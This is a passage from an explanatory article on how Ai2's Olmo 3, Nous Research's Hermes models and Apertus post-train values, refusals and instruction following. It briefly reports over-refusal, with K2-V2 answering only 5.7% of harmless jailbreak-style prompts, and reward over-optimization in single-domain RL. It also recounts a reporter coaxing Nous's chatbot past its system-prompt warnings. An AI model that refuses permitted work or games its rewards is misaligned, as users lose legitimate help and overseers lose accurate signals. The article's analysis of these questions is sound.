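where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how quickly a change in the probabilities counts as enough.

The two models are identical at the start, so $m$ is zero for both answers and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. Suppose training makes each token of the chosen answer about 10% more likely on average, and each token of the rejected answer about 10% less likely. Ai2 set $\beta$ to 5, so the expression inside $\sigma$ comes to roughly 5 × 0.2 = 1, and $\sigma$ gives 0.73. A pair's effect on the model is proportional to $1-\sigma$, which has now fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, so training concentrates on pairs that the model doesn't yet separate. Dividing by length keeps long traces from dominating, since a trace of 10,000 tokens would otherwise add up 20 times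 as many small changes as an answer of 500 tokens.

This formula measures only how far the model has moved toward one answer relative to the other, not how good either answer is. Delta Learning, which Ettinger and colleagues credit to earlier work by Geng and others, makes use of this. If the chosen answer is reliably better than the rejected one, the model can learn from the difference, even when the chosen answer would be useless as an example to imitate. For each prompt, a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters writes the chosen answer and one with 0.6 billion writes the rejected answer, so Think's preference data doesn't need a judge.

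The team tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. When they trained it to imitate the chosen answers with more SFT, the average fell to 64.5. When they instead used the same answers in DPO, with the small model's answers as the rejected ones, the average rose to 72.9. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, the model scored 58.8 before either kind of training, 52.8 after imitation and 66.3 after DPO. However, DPO lowered its IFEval score by 4.5 points. The team conjectures that imitation failed because Qwen's answers were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but it shows that answers that make a model worse when it imitates them can still improve it when used in DPO pairs.

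An experiment on the Instruct model supports the same conclusion. The team updated its older preference data, using better models to write the answers and a better judge, but the average score did not improve (55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old data). Nearly all the answers were now good, so the judge was choosing between answers of similar quality. The score rose to 56.3 when the team made sure weak models wrote some of the answers, and to 57.4 when it also used the worst answer as the rejected one. Combining these pairs with the Qwen pairs gave 60.4.

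This matters for a group with its own values, because a model trained on a pair of answers can learn any difference between them, intended or not. Answers from a large Qwen model and a tiny one differ in knowledge, fluency and length. In a fifth of the unfiltered Qwen pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and models trained on such pairs became long-winded. For Instruct, Ai2 had to limit the difference to 100 tokens in the chat data. To teach a model even-handedness about immigration, a group would want pairs that differ a lot in even-handedness and as little as possible in anything else. Delta Learning as Ai2 used it doesn't supply such pairs, because the two Qwen models may well take the same side. Bhatia and colleagues had found standard preference data weak at changing a model's stances for much the same reason.

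### OlmoRL

The reinforcement learning stage, OlmoRL, uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) with most of the fixes from the previous section. It raises the upper clipping limit, counts every token equally, and drops the division by the standard deviation and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. It also multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the probabilities that the trainer and the answer-generating software assign to that token, to correct for the mismatch between them. The 32-billion-parameter run caps this ratio at 2.

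The roughly 105,000 prompts for Think fall into four domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What sets the reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 30,186 | Small programs that check each constraint | 1 if the answer meets every constraint, otherwise 0 |
| Mathematics | 30,186 | An algebra program that compares the result with the reference answer | 1 or 0 |
| Code | 23,110 | Test cases | The share passed, or 1 only if all pass |
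| General chat | 21,387 | A Qwen 3 32B judge | Between 0 and 1 |

The chat prompts come in equal parts from Tülu 3, a newer version of WildChat and a set of college exam questions. The exam questions have reference answers, but much of the rest is open-ended. WildChat contains a lot of role-play. In a draft of the chat data with about 58,000 prompts, a character named Natsuki appeared 1,284 times, and the team capped every character at ten. WildChat also includes political debates, so a question such as whether to close the gates to immigration could appear in this stage too. The judge's instructions list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and suitable detail, but don't explain how to apply them to a political question.

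Training on all four domains together seems to limit the side effects. When the team trained on instruction following alone, higher IFEval scores came with lower scores on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares chat answers. With the mixture, both scores held up. The model also earned lower training rewards in each domain than in single-domain runs, but it did no worse on the tests. This suggests that part of the extra reward in the single-domain runs came from over-optimization.

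Most of the engineering went into generating answers faster. The 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 had spent more time on training than on generation. Olmo's reasoning traces averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and in one representative run, generating a batch took 1,000 seconds and training on it took 125, so the trainer was idle most of the time. Waiting for the longest answer in a batch could waste up to 54% of the computation, so Ettinger and colleagues had the generating GPUs start a new answer as soon as an old one finished. They also updated the weights on these GPUs mid-answer, without pausing generation. In a small benchmark, these changes and better threading raised the speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second. Reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter Think model had originally taken about 15 days. When the team repeated the run on the new system, it took six days and reached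 similar performance, which is also modest evidence that the team can reproduce its own results.

### What each stage added

After the first release, the team resumed the 32-billion-parameter run on 224 GPUs for another 21 days, extending it from 750 steps to 2,300, and called the result Olmo 3.1 Think. They stopped because they ran out of compute, and performance had not yet levelled off.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think |
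|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (code) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO gave the largest gain in code, and reinforcement learning gave by far the largest gain in instruction following. DPO also raised the chat score by nearly ten points, but reinforcement learning then lowered it to exactly where SFT had left it.

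A group short of money might want to skip a training stage. In a comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model, the average score was 70.1 with SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added and 74.1 with both. These scores come from single runs, so differences of a point or less don't mean much, but DPO looks like the better choice for a group that can afford only one of the two, because it takes less compute. For the largest model, each job to test DPO learning rates took about 18 hours on 64 GPUs, while the first reinforcement learning run took about five days on 224.

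### The parts that carry values

A group that wanted Olmo to behave differently would probably start with the safety and chat data. Three of the datasets in the table below deal with refusals, and all three came from Ai2's earlier research. CoCoNot contains requests that a model should not comply with, while WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain direct and adversarial safety prompts. OpenAssistant consists of conversations written by volunteers.

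| Source of prompts | Think SFT (32B) | Think DPO | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 9,549 | 927 | 10,957 | 2,203 |
| WildGuardMix | 36,673 | 5,338 | 49,373 | 12,037 |
| WildJailbreak | 40,002 | 5,616 | 49,965 | 12,431 |
| WildChat | 76,209 | 40,701 | 302,406 | 30,248 |
| OpenAssistant | 6,647 | 1,762 | 7,132 | 493 |
| All prompts in the stage | 2,253,916 | 200,000 | 2,152,112 | 259,922 |

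The refusal sets make up just under 4% of Think's SFT data and about 5% of Instruct's. The reinforcement learning data has no safety category.

For the immigration question, the WildChat answers are probably more important than any of the refusal sets, because they show the model how to discuss ordinary contested subjects. A group could keep the prompts, write or generate new answers that follow its own value specification, and rerun SFT. It would also have to decide what to do about the base model, which has already been trained on examples of assistant behavior. Ai2 deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining, a stage of 100 billion tokens near the end of base model training. Since that data is public, a group could remove those examples and repeat the stage, which took Ai2 about a day and a half with two parallel runs on 512 GPUs each. Nobody outside Meta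 can make that kind of change to Llama, but few small groups could pay to make it to Olmo.

Deleting one kind of training data can make a model worse at unrelated tasks. In early experiments on the preference mixture, leaving out the safety prompts lowered scores by 17.5 points on a coding test and 10 points on AlpacaEval. Leaving out the instruction-following prompts hurt coding even more. The team found no consistent link between the subject of the prompts and the skills that improved, and chose its final mixture by testing nine candidates. A group that removed a refusal set it disagreed with could damage an unrelated skill, and would only find out by running the whole set of tests.

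The tests also reflect values. All six safety benchmarks that Ai2 used during development rely on WildGuard, a classifier from the same research as the WildGuardMix training data, to decide whether an answer is harmful or is a refusal. HarmBench, one of the six, counts copyright infringement and misinformation as harms, so a model trained to quote song lyrics freely would lose points for behaving as intended. A high average can also hide excessive refusal. K2-V2, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters from the LLM360 project, scores 88.5, higher than any Olmo Think model, by refusing nearly everything that looks like a jailbreak. It answers only 5.7% of the harmless prompts in the WildJailbreak test.

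### Refusals that moved from stage to stage

Ai2 has in effect retrained one of its own models to refuse differently. Instruct starts from the Think model after SFT, rather than from the base model, and goes through SFT again with direct answers in place of reasoning traces. At 7 billion parameters, the Think model refused 23% of the harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak test and answered 99% of the harmless ones. After the second round of SFT, it refused 81% and answered 88%. Both rounds took their refusal prompts from the same sets, so the new answers, or the lack of a reasoning trace, probably account for most of the change. The test resembles the training data, which inflates the result, but this is still good evidence for Ai2's view, because a single round of SFT on between 8 and 64 GPUs was enough to greatly change how often the model refuses harmful prompts.

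DPO then undid some of this training. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, refusals of the harmful prompts fell from 83.5% to 51.5%, while the share of harmless prompts it answered rose from 86.9% to 99.6%. Refusals fell even though the preference data included nearly 27,000 safety prompts. In the Qwen pairs, the chosen answer is whatever the larger Qwen model wrote, and that model refuses only about 26% of the harmful prompts in this test. DPO may have made Olmo respond more like Qwen. A group that carefully rewrote the SFT answers but left the preference data alone could lose much of its change during DPO.

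The effects of the extended reinforcement learning run are harder to explain. Between Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, although none of the training data was meant to teach refusals. The model also refused more harmless prompts, and its bias score on ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, rose from 9.2 to 12.3. Ettinger and colleagues attribute better mathematics, reasoning and instruction following to the extra training, and write that most other benchmarks barely changed apart from AlpacaEval. The Qwen judge may have scored refusals highly on some of the chat prompts. Outsiders could investigate this because the prompts, the code, the judge's instructions and both checkpoints are public, which would not be possible with a closed model. A conclusive answer would probably require repeating the run without the chat data.

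So a group that changes the values in one stage has to measure them again after every later stage, and may have to add its own examples to each. The reinforcement learning problems, however, seem to need little adjustment for a different model. Ai2 removed the problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved in more than five of eight attempts, then used the same selection as a starting point for the larger model.

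The most direct test of Ai2's view would be for an outside group to retrain Olmo with its own refusal and chat data and evaluate the result alongside the original. In a related case, the Apertus team rewrote NVIDIA's safety answers, which shows that outsiders do edit published data when they disagree with it.

Llama 3.1 is a more revealing comparison because several groups have post-trained the same base model. In the evaluation by Lambert and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 76.5 on the safety tests with Meta's post-training, 88.3 with Ai2's and 57.9 with Nous Research's Hermes 3 recipe. Ai2's lead is unsurprising, since it chose the tests and had trained on related data. But the scores vary widely, and neither Ai2 nor Nous had access to Llama's training data. The weights and a group's own post-training data are apparently enough to make a model refuse more or less than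 its makers intended. Groups need the rest of the model flow to find out why the model refuses what it does, or to change something the base model learned.

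## The view that each user should set the values: Nous Research's Hermes models

If a group retrains Olmo to refuse more or less often, everyone who downloads the result gets that group's choices. Nous Research, an American start-up, wants to leave those choices to each user. In *Freedom at the Frontier*, its August 2024 announcement of Hermes 3, the company complained that many closed models refuse simple questions and "hallucinate an authority's form of morality", and promised models that adapt to individuals instead.

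Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) argue for this view in *Hermes 3 Technical Report*. They think guardrails belong in the applications people build around a language model, because the model can do very little by itself and affects the world only through those applications. A guardrail inside the model blocks a line of thought in advance for every user, including those with a good reason to follow it. For Hermes, they write, "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime". They think the model should instead exactly follow its system prompt, the text placed before a conversation that governs how the model treats everything after it. Nous calls such a model "neutrally aligned".

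On immigration, for example, a campaign group could write a system prompt asking for the case for open borders, its opponents could ask for the case against them, and a school could ask for both sides. In Nous's view, the same model should give all three what they asked for.

### Hermes 3 and the blank system prompt

Nous made Hermes 3 by post-training Llama 3.1 on about 390 million tokens of examples. It filtered refusals and badly formatted answers out of the data. Role-play made up 6.1% of the tokens, and a category called "steering and alignment" made up 2.5%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the 405-billion-parameter version took 2,086 GPU hours, or about 16 hours on 128 GPUs. Nous also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), but it barely helped the larger models, so Nous kept the SFT weights for those.

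When Nous's team first prompted the largest Hermes 3, they left the system prompt blank and asked "Who are you?" The model acted out a frightened person with amnesia who didn't know where they were. Users later found that smaller versions did this too, though less often. Nous presented the behavior as a mystery for the community to explore, but the stage directions in the answer suggest that the role-play data contributed. When a model has no system prompt, its training data determines how it answers.

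Hermes 3 also followed instructions less well than Meta's own post-trained versions of the same base models. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, the 8-billion-parameter Hermes 3 scored 62.3 and Meta's version scored 80.2. At 405 billion parameters the gap was much smaller, 84.9 against 87.1.

### DataForge

Hermes 4 followed in August 2025, in versions with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Users can switch its reasoning on or off. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 5 million examples, 3.5 million of which contain reasoning.

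A system called DataForge generated much of the data. It sends a passage of web text through a series of processing steps, or nodes. One node might turn a Wikipedia article into a rap song. The next writes a task about the song, such as a request for a rhetorical analysis, and another answers it. A judge model then grades the answer for qualities such as coherence, relevance, complexity, style and tone. If the answer fails, DataForge revises it until it passes, or discards the example once the attempts run out.

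Each node has declared input requirements and output guarantees. DataForge connects node A to node B whenever A's guarantees meet B's requirements, and it makes each example by taking a random path through the resulting graph. Developers can therefore add a node without connecting it by hand. Every graph has one entrance and one exit, so it can also serve as a node in a larger graph.

Nous always used different models for answering and judging, because a judge may recognize and favor its own writing. It also trained Hermes on the intermediate steps, so the model learned to write tasks, answer them, and grade answers.

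The judge's rubric is the obvious place for a group to add criteria from its own value specification. But the training data reflects values even if nobody does that. Suppose DataForge turns an article about border policy into a debate transcript and then asks which side argued better. The answering model has to pick one, and Hermes learns from its choice. A rubric about coherence and tone wouldn't catch a lean in either direction.

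### Imitating the answers that pass

Nous used rejection sampling to produce training data for reasoning. It had existing models attempt each task several times, used Atropos, its reinforcement learning framework, to check the attempts with roughly a thousand task-specific verifiers, and kept successful ones for training. Tasks from one source, InternBootcamp, yielded 70,000 successful attempts at about 1,000 kinds of reasoning problem. Another environment rewarded the model for presenting its answer in the requested format, one of over 150, whether or not the answer was correct.

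The name Atropos has caused some confusion about how Hermes 4 learned to reason. VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* quotes an investor in Nous who said the model was "trained on RL data". The phrase is defensible, since reinforcement learning environments produced the data, but Teknium and colleagues trained Hermes 4 itself only with SFT. They even had an environment that could adjust its difficulty during live reinforcement learning, and used it just to collect successful attempts. In simplified form, training on these attempts maximizes

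$$\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad y_i\sim q(\cdot\mid x),\quad r_i\in\{0,1\}$$

where $q$ is the model that wrote the attempts $y_i$ at problem $x$, and $r_i$ is 1 if the verifier passed attempt $i$.

If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, Hermes 4 is trained to imitate only those two. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) would also have made the six failures less likely and, more importantly, would have kept drawing new attempts from Hermes 4 as it learned. Instead, $q$ stayed fixed, with attempts coming from DeepHermes, an earlier Nous reasoning model, and from larger models. For some coding tasks, DeepSeek R1 wrote the reasoning.

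So Hermes 4's reasoning comes from filtered imitation. This still produced a capable model. The largest version scored 81.9% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition with reasoning on and 11.4% with it off, while the May 2025 version of R1 scored 86.5%. The method is practical for a small group, which can collect the traces once and then run ordinary SFT, avoiding many of the failures that users of reinforcement learning software report. But the student can discover a method that none of its teachers used only by generalizing from their examples. The 14-billion-parameter Hermes scored only 55.4% on the same competition, against 77.5% for Alibaba's own post-trained Qwen3 14B. A group that starts from a good open-weight family can easily end up with a weaker reasoner than the family's maker did.

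### Teaching the model to stop thinking

The 14-billion-parameter model also often failed to finish its reasoning. In 60% of its attempts on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it reached its limit of 40,960 tokens before it was done. Its training examples had contained at most 16,000 tokens, so it had not been trained to stop after a much longer attempt.

Teknium and colleagues fixed this with a second round of SFT. They let the model reason for 30,000 tokens, inserted the marker that ends its reasoning, and had it write an answer. On these examples, they trained it only on that marker and the one that ends the whole response, to teach it when to stop without changing how it reasons. They mixed in some ordinary training data to preserve its other skills.

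| Benchmark | Score before | Score after | Unfinished before | Unfinished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 28.2% | 0.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.7 | 46.8 | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 57.4 | 60.2 | 18.2% | 0.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6 | 42.5 | 60.0% | 0.1% |

The share of unfinished answers fell by at least 98.9% on every benchmark, more than the 65–79% VentureBeat reported. Accuracy fell most on AIME 2025, by 1.9 points, or 3.9% of the earlier score.

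Learning to stop probably explains less of the programming gain than the table suggests. In an earlier experiment with a limit of 20,000 tokens, the team ran a control that replaced the cut-off examples with random ones from the first round. The control's LiveCodeBench score rose to 46.0, higher than the final model's. The team suspected that the second round of training happened to correct a bug in the first. In the same experiment, training on the whole cut-off trace, rather than just the markers, raised the share of unfinished science answers from 18.2% to 49.6%, perhaps because the model learned to imitate rambling. Training on the markers alone stopped the rambling, but the 20,000-token limit lowered the AIME 2024 score by nearly 20 points, so Nous chose 30,000. It didn't think the two larger models needed this stage.

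### What Nous has released

The technical report puts the dataset at 19 billion tokens, while Nous Research's model card, *Hermes-4-14B*, gives about 60 billion, apparently because the card counts every pass through the data. Nous trained for 9,000 steps, each with 384 sequences of 16,384 tokens, which comes to 56.6 billion tokens, or about three passes through the 19 billion. The card's figure for Hermes 3, 1.2 billion tokens, is also about three times the 390 million in the Hermes 3 report.

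At launch, Nous Research said that the technical report "details the entirety of its creation process". A group that wanted to repeat the process would still be missing some important parts:

| Part of Hermes 4 | Availability |
|---|---|
| Weights of all three models | Public |
| Atropos and its environments | Public |
| Modified training code | Public |
| Answers from the evaluations | Public |
| Hermes 3 dataset, much of which Nous reused | Public since July 2025 |
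| Full Hermes 4 dataset | Not among Nous's listed releases |
| DataForge software | Not among Nous's listed releases |

Another group could run the public environments with the same teacher models and collect similar reasoning traces, but it would have to rebuild DataForge from the description. It also couldn't search the full dataset for Hermes's training data about immigration, as it could with Olmo. Users can set the values they want through the system prompt, but they can't fully inspect the model's default values.

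### RefusalBench

Nous built a benchmark, RefusalBench, to measure how often Hermes 4 answers requests that leading models usually refuse. The team listed 32 categories of these requests and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 classified each response as a refusal or not. Refusals generally lower a model's score, but Nous reversed the scoring for three categories: specific harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

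| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B, reasoning | 74.3 |
| Hermes 4 70B, reasoning | 59.5 |
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B, no reasoning | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 11.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.60 |

The comparison with Llama is the most informative, because Nous and Meta post-trained the same base model and got very different results. The lead over Grok 4 is less secure, because it amounts to about ten prompts. Hermes also answers many more prompts when it reasons first, as does Qwen3 14B. Ai2 found that Olmo's Think model also refused far fewer harmful prompts than its Instruct model. Reasoning may make models less likely to refuse, or the reasoning data may contain fewer refusals.

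Nous Research describes a high score as "conforming to your values, without censorship", but the test only counts refusals and doesn't measure whether a model follows any user's values. The highest-scoring model would be a poor choice for a user who wants a cautious one, unless its system prompt could make it cautious. Nous could test this by giving Hermes a strict system prompt and a permissive one, and measuring how well it follows each.

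Nous's evidence on this is mostly anecdotal. In one probe, a system prompt told several models to stop flattering the user. Teknium and colleagues report that most models changed only their surface politeness, while Hermes also changed its reasoning. In another, they replaced the word "assistant" with "me" in the hidden text that marks the model's turn, and Hermes often began to speak as a peer. These examples suggest that Hermes is unusually pliable. On IFEval, though, the largest Hermes 4 scored 81.5 with reasoning on, while the four comparable models scored between 90.0 and 91.6. IFEval tests matters such as format and wording rather than values, but the lower score is still a weakness in a model meant to do what its users ask.

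### From Hermes 4.3 to Hermes Agent

Nous Research released Hermes 4.3 by early December 2025. The company's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* presents it as roughly equal to the 70-billion-parameter Hermes 4 at half the size. Nous post-trained it over the internet, starting from a 36-billion-parameter base model by ByteDance.

Large training runs normally need very fast links between GPUs, which constantly exchange updates. Nous's Psyche network instead connects machines in separate data centers. An optimizer called DisTrO makes the exchange more efficient and lets the GPUs keep computing during it. A program on the Solana blockchain tracks the state of the run, while the updates travel directly between machines. The Hermes 4.3 run averaged 144,000 tokens per second across 24 nodes, which Nous says matched the speed of conventional training.

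Nous had first trained the model conventionally for comparison, and it released both versions. The Psyche version did better on a set of benchmarks. This suggests that groups without a large cluster could pool their machines without losing quality. It doesn't show that spreading the work out improves a model, because the two runs used different optimizers. The groups would still need data center hardware and would have to agree on the training data.

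The Hermes line seems to have paused there. In late October 2026, Nous Research's list of later releases included a mathematics model, a programming model and Hermes Agent, but no newer Hermes model. Hermes Agent is a program that runs on a user's own server, carries out tasks and remembers what it learns. In June 2026 the company added a desktop version, and The Decoder's *Nous Research releases Hermes Desktop, an open-source AI agent for every platform* reported that users could choose from more than 300 models through Nous's portal. This gives users more choice, but an agent running on another company's model is also subject to that company's refusals.

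Nous returned to post-training in November 2026 with Arete-27B, for a quite different purpose. According to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*, Nous retrained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B "to reinforce Western values". Nous used about 52.8 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what it used for each Hermes 4 model. On Nous's own evaluation, the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, about the level of the Western models it tested, and the model kept its ability to carry out tasks. Nous concluded that "the values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away".

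### Is a compliant model neutral?

Arete makes it harder to call Nous neutral, since this time the company openly chose the values. But critics could make the same objection to Hermes, because removing refusals from the data is a decision about how a model should behave, just as adding them is. The reversed categories in RefusalBench are another such decision. If guardrails belong only in the surrounding application, a neutral model should answer requests in those categories too and leave the application to block them. Nous evidently thinks a model should refuse some requests, and most people would agree with the three categories it picked. Its disagreement with Anthropic or OpenAI is then about which requests a model should refuse.

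Nous can reasonably reply that a user can add restrictions to a permissive model through the system prompt but often can't remove them from a strict one, so the permissive model leaves more of the decision to the user. This is a good argument for calling Hermes steerable, but it works less well for opinions, because a user can override a model's lean only after noticing it. Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT can quickly give a model a stance on immigration that nobody intended, and SFT is the only kind of post-training Hermes 4 had.

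Nous's promise of a model aligned to "you" also depends on who writes the system prompt. People who run Hermes on their own computers write it themselves, but those who use it through a company's website usually don't. The company may instruct the model to serve the company's interests, and a model that follows its system prompt exactly gives these users little protection.

Nous's own chatbot is an example. In 2024 a reporter found that it balked at requests such as how to make methamphetamine. In VentureBeat's *Unrestricted AI group Nous Research launches first chatbot with guardrails*, Nous replied that it had not modified the model and that the warnings came from the system prompt, which is where Nous thinks such rules belong. It described them as "common sense warnings rather than hard-stop rails". But the reporter got the chatbot to comply in a longer conversation, so an application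 that needs a restriction would need something stronger than a prompt, such as a separate filter on the answers.

### The same compliance for harmful users

A person who downloads the weights can remove any filter and write any system prompt, so guardrails in the application don't bind the people most likely to cause harm. Nous Research's *Open Source AI Ethics*, an essay from before the 2024 American election, answers this objection by arguing that tools are neutral, since a hammer can build a house or kill someone, and that search engines and books already contain dangerous information. It adds that closed systems leak, as a model from the French company Mistral did, and that open systems let outside researchers find flaws. The essay also asks readers on the left whether they would trust Donald Trump with control of powerful AI, and readers on the right whether they would trust Kamala Harris.

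The last argument is probably the most persuasive, but like the one about leaks, it supports open weights rather than compliant models. Ai2 publishes more of its process than Nous does and still trains Olmo to refuse some requests. The argument about available information gets weaker as models improve, because a capable model can sometimes look at a failed attempt and explain what went wrong, which a book can't do.

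Nous's later work suggests a better defense. If about 50 million tokens can change how an open-weight model answers sensitive questions, its refusals would hardly have stopped a determined group with some technical skill. Meta had already published Llama 3.1, so Hermes gave such a group little that it couldn't have made for itself. Hermes makes more difference to people who lack the skill or patience to retrain a model, because they can download one instead. The Hermes 4 14B page showed 196,347 downloads in one month. Most of those users presumably have harmless reasons for wanting fewer refusals. How much the others matter depends on what the model can help them do. RefusalBench can't measure that, because it records only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was useful.

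## The view that a community should publish its values and train on them: Apertus

Nous Research leaves the values to whoever writes the system prompt. The Swiss project Apertus, led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing center CSCS, expects a whole society to share one model and wants that model to follow principles anyone can read. In their report on Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues argue that language models are becoming infrastructure, and that public institutions should build them in the open so that people don't depend on a few providers. They extend this to "open values", so the project publishes a charter for the model's behavior and the method used to train the model to follow it.

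*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly argues for Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, on the grounds that the public can understand and debate a clear list of principles much more easily than the scattered choices of crowdworkers. Anthropic wrote its principles down years before Apertus. Besides its charter, the Swiss team publishes the training prompts, the templates used to bring the charter into training, and a copy of the model after each stage.

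The charter has 11 sections and came out with the first Apertus models in September 2025. How much a charter can shape a model's behavior depends partly on how specific it is. *C3AI* (2025) cites research by Kundu and others, who found that a few general principles about the good of humanity made an assistant relatively harmless, while specific ones helped steer its finer behavior. For example, if a user asks whether to stop immigration, a principle of respect for everyone would rule out abuse but wouldn't settle whether the model should take a side.

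People can read a published charter, but whether it is theirs depends on who had a say in it. Researchers have tried several ways of asking people what a charter should contain.

### Ways to collect a community's values

The most direct way is to have people write and vote on rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to propose guidelines for how an AI should behave and to vote on them. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and fine-tuned a model on the resulting constitution. Four of the researchers did the rewriting, so even this method left the final wording to a small team. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* says the public's model performed as well or even better, but objects that the process amounts to majority rule. If 60% of the participants wanted the model to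 defend tighter borders, the other 40% would get a model that argued against their view.

PRISM instead keeps the participants apart. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including census-representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data, reports that the participants represent 75 countries and describes the format. Each participant first wrote a "constitution" of two to five sentences about how an AI should behave, and described their own values. They then opened conversations with a prompt of their choice and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants couldn't see the underlying scores of 1 to 100, so the numbers wouldn't influence them. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two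 answers to rate at each turn.

Every PRISM rating links to a profile of the person who gave it. A developer can therefore compare what people say they want with what they choose, or train different models for different groups. But the participants all worked in English, which is a limitation for Switzerland, a country with four national languages.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset covers more languages. People pick the best of four answers to a prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, including French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where they disagreed.

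The four answers in Community Alignment are also deliberately different. If a model answers the same question four times, the answers tend to be similar. When all four answers about immigration are careful and neutral, people can only choose between styles of prose, and their choices don't show which side they would have preferred. Bhatia and colleagues encountered this limit with standard preference pairs. Community Alignment uses negatively correlated sampling, which generates the answers as a set and makes them differ from one another, so that people's choices can reveal a difference in values.

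People showed almost no preference for answers that agreed with them, at least in the Community Alignment dataset. This matters because a model trained on such a preference might learn to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared the chosen answer with each of the three others in 3,144 English examples from the dataset. The chosen answer was more agreeable in 16.5% of the comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%, with no difference in the rest.

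A developer still has to decide what to do when people disagree. Suppose six out of ten people prefer an answer that supports tighter borders and four prefer one that opposes them. Training only on the winning answer is majority rule again. Training on all ten choices gives the minority some influence, but Liu and colleagues found that post-trained models tend to lean further toward one group than their data does. Training a separate model for each group avoids the conflict, but the groups no longer share a model.

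The Apertus team tried PRISM as a source of prompts for its charter stage but got better results from a set of safety prompts. The stage doesn't use ratings, so PRISM's participants could have contributed their questions but not their judgments of the answers.

### The stages before the charter

The smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion parameters, goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning and general preference training before the charter stage. The SFT data included the 88 questions and answers about the charter. Reinforcement learning ran for 480 steps on the smaller model, or about a million attempts at problems, and for 180 steps on the 70-billion-parameter model. It raised scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test, by 5.6 points for the smaller model and 7.3 for the larger one.

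Apertus uses direct preference optimization (DPO) in two forms. Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of answers from other models. In online DPO, the model in training writes several new answers to each prompt (12 for the smaller model and eight for the larger), a Qwen judge scores them, and the best and worst become a training pair. From the same SFT checkpoint of the smaller model, online DPO raised the IFEval score from 80.2 to 86.1, while offline DPO left it at 80.0. Reinforcement learning scored about as high as online DPO, even though online DPO used no program to check the constraints. Running online DPO after reinforcement learning raised the score further, to 89.6.

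Settings tuned on the small model failed on the large one. In a trial with the older 70-billion-parameter Apertus, they cut the average answer from 280 tokens to 160 and lowered the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. Reinforcement learning had also shortened the new 70-billion-parameter model's answers, from 367 tokens to 253. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a round of offline DPO first, which raised the length to about 500, and then online DPO at a lower learning rate. A group that develops its recipe on a small model to save money will probably have to redo some of the tuning on the large one.

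The released 8-billion-parameter model is very good at following instructions, scoring 87.1 on IFEval, higher than every other model of its size in the comparison, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B at 84.3. It is much weaker at difficult mathematics, scoring 23.8% on the 2025 AIME with reasoning switched on, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scores 69.1%. The team's experiments with SFT data suggest that the two skills conflict. When the model reasoned before answering, training on reasoning traces raised its scores on mathematics tests by 7 to 18 points. It also lowered its scores on two tests of instruction following by 12 to 14 points, mostly because about a quarter of the traces fell into repetition and never finished.

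### How the charter stage works

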